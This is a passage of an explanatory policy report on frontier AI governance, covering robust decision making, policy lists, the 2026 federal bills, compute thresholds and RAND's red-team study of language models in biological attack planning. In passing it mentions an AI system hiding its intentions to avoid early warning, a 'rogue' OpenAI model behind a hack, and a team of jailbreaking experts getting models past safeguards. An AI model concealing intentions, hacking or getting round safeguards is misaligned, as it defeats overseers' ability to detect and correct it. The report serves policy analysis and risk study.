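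A memo that recommends reporting without giving a probability therefore leaves out what its advice depends on. An official can't tell whether the author puts the risk between 6% and 31% or never considered licensing. The author could fix this without a precise forecast by stating the probability at which the recommendation would change.

### RAND's robust decision making

RAND has a formal four-step method for finding such turning points, called robust decision making (RDM). It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which decision makers do not know or agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running the analysis "backward", starting with a proposed plan and looking for the futures in which it fails.

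1. Decision structuring: the participants set out their goals, the choices open to them and the main uncertainties.
2. Case generation: analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times to see how the plan performs under different assumptions.
3. Scenario discovery: they use statistics to identify the combinations of conditions that make the plan fail.
4. Trade-off analysis: decision-makers compare ways to reduce those weaknesses and judge whether the improvement is worth the cost.

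The participants can then revise the plan and repeat the process until they settle on one that performs well across a wide range of futures.

In 2007 RAND applied the method to the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 cases, mainly when precipitation fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Checking supply and demand every five years, and correcting any large gap, reduced failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also increased recycling and storage and failed in 25 cases. This version won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

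In the other example, Congress was debating in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that future Congresses would give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The guarantee saved money under most plausible combinations. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, although they were judging their own organisation's work.

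RAND lists water, energy and coastal planning among the areas where it uses robust decision making (RDM). Advanced AI fits the definition of deep uncertainty at least as well, but it is harder to model. Hydrologists disagree about future rainfall, but they understand how rain reaches an aquifer well enough to model it. Nobody understands nearly as well how a licensing rule changes the chance that people lose control of AI, so running a model many times would mostly reproduce the analysts' guesses.

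Less formal versions are possible. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that some proposals look good at first but fail "scenario scrutiny", which means tracing their effects through an imagined future. RDM also involves asking what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another, which doesn't require a computer. In the invented example, a person who puts the risk at 10% should prefer licensing to reporting only if licensing would cost less than about 6.4 in a harmless world, rather than the 20 assumed above. Two people who disagree can then argue about that cost.

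### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Actual lists of recommendations rarely include this sort of calculation. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (April 2023), Luke Muehlhauser gave his personal guesses about which US policies would reduce existential risk from AI "in expectation". He worked at Open Philanthropy and sat, without pay or shares, on the board of the AI company Anthropic.

| Idea | Purpose or detail |
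|---|---|
| Control exports of frontier models | Limit the spread of models above a capability or spending threshold, and restrict some remote access |
| Require security features on advanced chips | Check compliance, monitor or limit use, and perhaps shut chips down remotely |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Show the government where dangerous training could take place |
| License the development of frontier models | Give the government more information and more control over their spread |
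| Set information security requirements | Protect models from theft through cyber, physical and staff security, including during training |
| Require safety testing | Include some evaluation by an independent auditor |
| Fund specific kinds of safety research | Improve methods for giving AI the intended goals, understanding its inner workings and evaluating it |
| Fund defensive information security research | Help stop dangerous models from spreading |
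| Create a narrow antitrust exemption | Let developers cooperate on safety and security |
| Require incident reporting | Track harms and near misses, as in aviation, with many reports kept confidential |
| Clarify developers' liability | Cover concrete physical or financial harm, including harm from negligent security |
| Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | For example, install a power cutoff switch that is not connected to a network |

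Muehlhauser wrote that none of his proposed policies had received enough scrutiny, and that many could do more harm than good even if his general view of AI was right. None was detailed enough to implement immediately, though experts had begun drafting details for most of them. Many experts opposed each one. He regarded existential risk as plausible and urgent but did not commit to a probability. He did not intend the post to convince anyone, and said it shouldn't. He published it because many people had asked him for ideas.

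He also named five groups of policies that he had deliberately left out:

- Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment already existed. He saw advantages and disadvantages, but thought some of his own ideas might depend on them.
- Subsidies for American chip factories or AI research might bring dangerous AI sooner. He had changed from weakly favouring them to weakly opposing them, with a possible exception for skilled immigration.
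- Rules that would only slow AI, such as a stricter copyright law for training data, might buy time. He gave priority to measures that also reduced the risk directly, and thought the ability to slow AI later mattered more than slowing it now.
- New international agreements or institutions were necessary, but he had not seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He suggested that the United States act first and then persuade others.
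- A national research cloud, which would give researchers shared computing power, would probably speed up AI and let more people train dangerous models.

These explanations make the list easier to judge than most. "In expectation" implies that Muehlhauser had weighed the good outcomes against the bad, but the post has no numbers to check this against. The caveats are also easy to lose, and an official who receives only the twelve headings gets much firmer advice than Muehlhauser gave.

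### Low-regret measures and a halt

By 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, was using regret openly as a standard. Some AI company employees had asked governments to "pace" frontier development, and the institute's researchers were unsure whether the benefits would exceed the costs. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore looked for ways to prepare for AI that automates AI research. They required each measure to:

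- target only activities that could cause serious, irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. Several depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's main office for evaluating AI.

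| Area | Examples or aim |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and publication of the principles that models are trained to follow |
| State capacity | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, and better intelligence on Chinese AI |
| Risk management | CAISI guidelines on unacceptable risk and on what to do when a model reaches a threshold |
| Verification | A public-private consortium, prizes and a pilot data centre for technology that can check how others use AI chips |
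| Resilience | Repairs to vulnerable software, screening of DNA orders, and $80 million a year to detect new pathogens |
| Competition with China | Tighter controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them |
| Diplomacy | Keep open the option of international cooperation on automated AI research |

The requirement about cost corresponds to the "unreal" column of the invented example. Better pathogen detection clearly meets it, because it would help against natural diseases. It is less clear that a longer American lead over China does. Fist and colleagues think a longer lead would give more time to manage the risks, and they list making data centres easier to build as one way to achieve it. Muehlhauser had come to suspect that some ways of boosting American AI did net harm by speeding up the technology. Whether such a policy is low-regret depends on how one thinks an AI race works.

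In their 2025 research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher start from a much higher estimate of the danger. They compare four possible responses to advanced AI, rate the risks of each, and list about 400 research questions.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "Off Switch", then halt frontier development together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
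| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold back rivals' AI projects by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries stop dangerous AI work on demand. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think that work could resume safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the Off Switch would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy, but they judge the risk in every other scenario unacceptable.

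The invented example can also include a halt, with a loss of 5 if the risk is real and 60 if it is not. The halt has the lowest expected loss only when the probability that the risk is real is above about 62%. Licensing is still the minimax regret choice, though its largest regret rises to 25. People who agree about every loss in the table can therefore reasonably disagree about a halt, with someone who thinks catastrophe is the default favouring it and someone who puts the risk at 10% rejecting it.

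The two programmes overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Both call for governments to know where the largest computers are and to be able to check what they are doing. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause without better verification technology, and say that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on that technology. Enforcing the halt that MIRI proposes would require much of the same technology.

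### Why strong remedies disappear

Policy memos may leave out licences and halts because officials and companies dislike them, not because anyone has shown that they are wrong. The history of licensing gives this suspicion some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. The political mood then turned against regulation, and the emerging consensus settled on a milder duty to adopt and publish safety frameworks. AI became more capable over the same period, which if anything strengthened the case for licences.

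Muehlhauser's list is evidence to the contrary. It includes licences and emergency shutdown, and he explains each omission. He left out the international proposals he had seen partly because of feasibility, but he also doubted that they would work. Fist and colleagues also have a substantive reason for caution, since they fear that governments would carry out regulation badly. They endorse the transparency provisions of a bill called the FRONTIER Act but set aside its wider regulatory powers as outside the scope of their report, so readers cannot tell whether they think those powers are unwise.

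An adviser can also honestly recommend a weaker measure because Congress is more likely to adopt it. At a probability of 40%, the invented figures give expected losses of 40 for inaction, about 29 for reporting and 24 for licensing. Licensing therefore reduces the expected loss by 16, and reporting by about 11. If Congress is less than about two-thirds as likely to adopt licensing as reporting, the adviser does more good by pressing for reporting. But the adviser would mislead readers by presenting this choice as a judgement about the merits of licensing rather than its chances in Congress.

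The usual defence of modest measures is that they make stronger ones possible later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulation now while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, flexible legal definitions, information-sharing with allies, better security and government testing of models. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. They reject the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. Two of their reasons are that it gives little guidance on what to regulate and that it could drive developers to countries with less oversight.

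Capacity matters for strong rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement to assess models before release would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with them. A licensing office without enough expert staff could cause long delays or approve models without properly checking them. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission that would first report within six months, but wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies straight away. Governments can therefore introduce some constraints while they are still building capacity.

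The reply depends on a warning arriving in time. In the invented example, let q be the chance that reports reveal a real danger early enough for the government to switch to licensing and limit the loss to 30. When the risk is real, the average regret from reporting is then 40 × (1 − q), which is less than licensing's largest regret of 20 only if q is above one half. Fist and colleagues themselves say that automated research could speed up AI with little warning. A system that hides its intentions or a slow legislature would also reduce q.

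Modest laws can also close off options, because a weak federal rule that displaces stronger state rules leaves governments with less power to act. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

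### The federal bills of December 2026

The bills now before Congress show that remedies that had seemed politically dead could return quickly. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, concentrated on audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On the same day, two other representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which put Muehlhauser's last idea into a bill. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

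*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more comprehensive proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
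| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards and power to block release |

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could require companies to observe limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That falls far short of MIRI's international halt but goes beyond the preparations the Institute for Progress proposed. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office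 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

The bills suggest that political resistance explains part of the earlier silence, because such a rapid return would be surprising if experts had rejected licensing and shutdown powers on their merits. The bills don't show how much it explains, because the evidence about AI changed along with the politics. The kill switch bill followed a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Schiff has also cited the original argument, writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard for years about "the existential threat to humankind".

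Government practice had already moved in the same direction. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a general launch in July. This approval system was not based on a detailed statute, and in August five Democratic senators objected to its "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Strong controls that officials improvise can be less predictable than a licence whose terms Congress has debated.

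Opponents mostly dispute how much economic harm strong measures would do. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* warns that development pauses, data centre bans and expansive regulation would hold back American companies and limit the economic benefits of AI. On this view, strong measures in the invented example would lose far more than 20 if the risk is unreal. Supporters of the bills need to answer this objection as well as estimate the danger.

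Asking for less has not guaranteed success either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This weakens the political argument for modest proposals, which works only if they are much more likely to pass. Stronger bills also face delays. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Any of the bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

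## Compute thresholds: giving an abstract worry a number

Many AI rules apply based on training compute because danger is a poor legal test. According to Anderljung and colleagues, there was no rigorous way in 2023 to predict whether a planned model would have broad and dangerous capabilities. Compute is a workable substitute because it is a single number, more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and companies have to budget for it anyway. A rule based on compute therefore covers models that might be dangerous, without determining whether they are.

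### How developers count operations

A standard approximation for language models is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

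6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations

10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A model half the size reaches the same total with twice as much text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the total. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters at a time, it could train on 167 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26.

A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. The GovAI paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

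### How 10^26 became the American figure

In March 2023 Matheny asked senators to consider tracking high-performance computing hardware, but gave no threshold. Six weeks later Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told a Senate subcommittee that companies should have to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters. In June Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the list to a House committee, but gave the figure for training runs as 10^26 operations. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* used the same figure as an example in July. In September Alstott (2023), testifying for RAND in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, kept 10^26 for models but suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips for clusters.

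| 2023 | Line for models | Line for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| April, Matheny | 10^27 "bit operations" | 1,000 AI chips |
| June, Matheny | 10^26 operations | 1,000 AI chips |
| July, Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 operations, as an example | None |
| September, Alstott | 10^26 operations | 10,000 advanced AI chips |
| October, the 2023 order | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^20 operations per second |

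The change between April and June may be smaller than it looks. Matheny did not define a bit operation, but US export rules for chips already multiplied the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If he meant the same measure, 10^27 bit operations is about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, or 1.25 × 10^26 at 8 bits.

None of these documents derives 10^26 from an estimate of danger. Anderljung and colleagues listed it among several options and made no definite recommendation. They liked the simplicity of a compute threshold, and estimated that a model of that size would cost roughly $100 million or more in compute alone, so its developer could probably afford to comply. They also suggested exempting everything below the threshold to protect small companies and universities. Alstott noted that 10^26 was several times the compute used for any AI system yet made, so the rule would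 burden future models but not existing products.

The 2023 order adopted the figure as a stopgap. Under the text in the Federal Register, the thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce, who was to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, had set others. Apparently no publicly released model crossed 10^26 before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty still had a purpose, because it covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models.

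The threshold for biological models was 1,000 times lower, at 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing in 2024, which puts 10^23 at about $70,000, within reach of many university laboratories. GovAI's paper had excluded narrow systems from its definition of frontier AI and suggested more targeted rules for those that design toxins or pathogens. The order instead applied the same reporting rule to biological models at the lower threshold. These models fit poorly within the order's wider definition of a dangerous model, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters crosses 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

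### The line for computing clusters

The order also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report where they were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Working at full capacity, it would reach the threshold for models in:

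10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity. At 40%, the same run would take about 29 days.

RAND's proposed threshold was much lower. Alstott did not name a chip, but Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, roughly three times as many as the A100.

| Cluster | Operations per second | Time to 10^26 at full capacity |
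|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A100s | 3.1 × 10^17 | About 10 years |
| 10,000 A100s | 3.1 × 10^18 | About a year |
| 10,000 H100s | 10^19 | About 116 days |
| The order's line | 10^20 | About 12 days |

The order's threshold was therefore about ten times higher than RAND's if "advanced" meant H100s, and about 32 times higher if it meant A100s. The order did not specify a numerical precision. H100s are about twice as fast at 8 bits, so using that precision would reduce the H100 figure to about five times.

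The owner of a cluster with half the capacity set in the order would not have had to report it, even though it could train a 10^26 model in about 23 days at full speed. The developer would still have had to report the model. But the order also called for a rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Under the interim test, that rule would have applied only if a training run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a 10^20 cluster, so a foreign customer could have avoided it by using a smaller cluster for longer. RAND's threshold would have caught this, but it would also have required reports from many more data centres, including some that would never train a frontier model.

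### What GovAI claimed for thresholds

In the longer GovAI paper, Heim and Koessler claim only that compute is the best available "initial filter" for finding general-purpose models that deserve attention. It is easy to calculate and available early. With a given training method, cutting compute usually makes the model less capable. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer uses without seeing the data or the model's design. And because compute is expensive, most small developers fall below the threshold.

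Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute reduces a model's loss, or error on its training task. Lower loss usually brings greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can bring greater risk. All three links are imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

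A threshold should therefore trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Heim and Koessler would use it to make companies notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. They would also allow some precautions, such as strong security during training, as long as the company could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The test results should then determine which lasting safety measures a model needs. Regulators in other fields work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

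Like some other measures, a compute threshold can be justified even to people who doubt Carlsmith's argument. They need to agree only that dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first in the largest models. This makes the threshold politically useful, but crossing it is not evidence that a model seeks power or can evade control.

### The European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold is only the default test, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the regulator can also consider the number of parameters, the results of capability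 tests and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to models below the threshold.

California's legislature first tried a threshold based on money. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, returned to a threshold of 10^26 operations but added a test of company size for the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same thresholds for compute and company size.

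| Law | Training compute | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No minimum | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

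Legislators also had to decide which operations to count. Developers usually improve a model after the main training run by fine-tuning it on smaller sets of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this work out, both because it added little compute and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. It usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. The EU and California included it. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, SB 53 covers the model, while a rule that counted only the main run would not. The legislators' choice now looks better than Heim and Koessler's recommendation, because reinforcement learning has become much more important since 2024.

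Official evidence on SB 53's first year will start to appear in 2027. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The state's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. The law shows that a state can impose duties based on the threshold after the federal government has abandoned it. It is too early to tell whether those duties have prevented any harm.

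### Hooker's criticism and what followed

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. She was also one of 24 people listed as authors on GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the paper cautioned that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore shortsighted and likely to fail.

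The first part of her argument is that compute tracks danger poorly even today. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor had made a similar point about a proposed reporting rule for cloud companies, in Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*. He said facial recognition has already caused harm but takes far less compute to build than a large language model. Heim and Koessler accept that many harmful systems fall below the threshold, but answer that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Discrimination, they say, calls for rules about how people use a system in areas such as hiring or education. This is a good reply as long as governments pass those other rules.

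The relationship between compute and capabilities also changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models as capable as those it once covered. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after three years a developer could match the original 10^26 model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would have to fall to about that level to cover the new model. Heim and Koessler expected this relationship to change gradually enough for regulators to keep up.

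Techniques applied after training have since become a more serious problem for these thresholds. A finished model often gives better answers if it uses more compute when it runs, which is called inference. It can reason for longer, or make many attempts and select the best. Heim and Koessler had reported that techniques applied after the main run could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 and still fall below even the EU's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests the gap could be larger still. A model trained with 10^24 operations could, with heavy use of inference, match a 10^26 model that answers in a single pass. The paper also finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

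Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model that somebody else has trained, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Anderljung and colleagues worried that a developer could release a model just below the threshold for anyone to download, and that somebody else could then train it past the threshold. They suggested some minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute.

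*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference. This is sensible in principle but hard to write into law, because training and inference compute don't simply add up. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that works through a million tokens on one difficult problem uses about 2 × 10^17 operations. That is negligible next to its training compute, but it may be enough to solve a problem the model would otherwise fail. Total inference across all uses is much larger, but it mainly measures how many people use the model. A developer also can't know either inference figure before training.

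Hooker was right that a compute threshold set in 2023 would become a poorer guide to capability. Her broader prediction of failure is harder to assess because it depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed threshold probably can't catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but it still works fairly well for finding the companies at the frontier, because the companies with the most compute can use the new techniques too. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues likewise expected the most capable models to keep using vast amounts of compute even as algorithms improved. They also noted that if millions of people could build dangerous models, governments might have to focus on how people use them and on defences against attacks.

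### How many models are above the line

When Kumar and Manning (2025) wrote *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* for GovAI in April 2025, 2 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 30 with more than 10^25. To forecast later counts, they assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold each year, divided it between training and other uses, and spread the training share over models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran this calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

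| Threshold | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new releases that year | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The central estimate is that about 24 models now exceed the American compute threshold. This is a forecast, and an exact count is difficult because companies don't necessarily disclose how much compute they use. The forecast may be too low, since it relies on a database that leaves out less prominent models. It also includes models that developers offer only in other countries, so the number covered by any one law is different.

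A rule that covered no released models in 2024 may therefore cover dozens by 2028. That could overload the regulator and bring smaller companies under the rule as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued from 2024, the $70 million run would cost about $31 million by late 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends 10^26 but predicts that the threshold will rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

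This conflicts with the efficiency argument for lowering the threshold. A threshold of 1.25 × 10^25, as in the earlier example, would cover up to about 77 models at the end of 2026, while one of 10^27 would cover about 2. The choice depends on what the law is for. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous when better models appear, so if that is the main concern, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the main concern is unfamiliar abilities that nobody has tested, the threshold can rise with the frontier. Tests showing that models just above the threshold pose little danger could also justify raising it.

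Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. It covers a steady 15 or so new models a year, so a regulator can plan its staffing. But if the largest training run reached 10^28 operations, a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 would fall outside the rule, even though it would still have the capabilities that had made such models worrying.

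### Other triggers, including the company itself

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, compares compute with three other kinds of trigger. Its main advice is to choose a metric that matches the rule's purpose, then check when people can measure it and whether outsiders can verify the result.

| What the trigger measures | Example | When the answer is available | Main difficulty |
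|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Employees or revenue | Before training | A small company can build a powerful model |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The link with danger is crude |
| Model | Score on a test for finding software flaws | After development | Too late to protect the model during training |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Misses models that a company uses only internally |

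A test of dangerous capabilities comes closest to measuring what regulators care about, but regulators can't use it to require a company to guard a model against theft during training. A developer may also be able to lower a test score without making the model safer. The usual compromise, which Heim and Koessler propose, is that compute triggers the first duties and test results trigger the later ones.

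Outside checks are weaker than the GovAI papers suggest. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer has used, but many of the largest developers own data centres, so there may be no independent provider to ask. The California report warns that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

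Entity-based regulation avoids part of this problem by placing duties on the company instead of on each model. Duties such as protecting whistleblowers, preventing theft and reporting incidents apply to the whole company, so it can't escape them by dividing its work among several smaller models. The duties can also cover systems that the company uses internally and never releases. The number of companies should also grow more slowly than the number of models, since one developer may release several models a year.

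The California report nevertheless advises against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a highly influential model. Anthropic and OpenAI may also look small by headcount, while a threshold based on total revenue could cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. The objection is weaker for industry-specific measures, such as a company's annual spending on AI research.

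SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. It rightly exempts the retailer, which has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But a start-up that trains such a model with investors' money and has little revenue is also exempt from the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, even if its model is as dangerous as those of its larger rivals. Legislators could close that gap by applying the revenue test only to paperwork and requiring every developer above the compute threshold to test and secure its models.

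## Experiments, security levels and exercises as evidence for officials

Officials usually want evidence of danger before they impose duties more burdensome than a compute threshold can justify, but nobody can observe a catastrophe in advance. Think tanks have tried to supply evidence through experiments on a single step of the feared event, structured interviews with experts, and exercises in which officials manage an imaginary crisis. RAND has used all three methods.

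### RAND's red-team study of biological attack planning

One of the most common warnings about misuse is that a language model could help people plan a biological attack they could not have planned alone. In September 2023 Alstott told senators, without citing a study, that existing models could already help nonstate actors carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. Some of his RAND colleagues were then testing a narrower version of the claim, and they reported their results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest).

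The experiment had 12 main teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, either LLM A or LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models.

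Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave first scores separately, met for two days to argue about the highest and lowest, and then scored again. The final measure was:

Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan with scores of 9 and 1 therefore gets 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score is appropriate because good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work.

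RAND also added three teams outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third consisted of experts in jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

| Teams | Number | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Little biology or AI experience, with a model | 2 | 1.69 |
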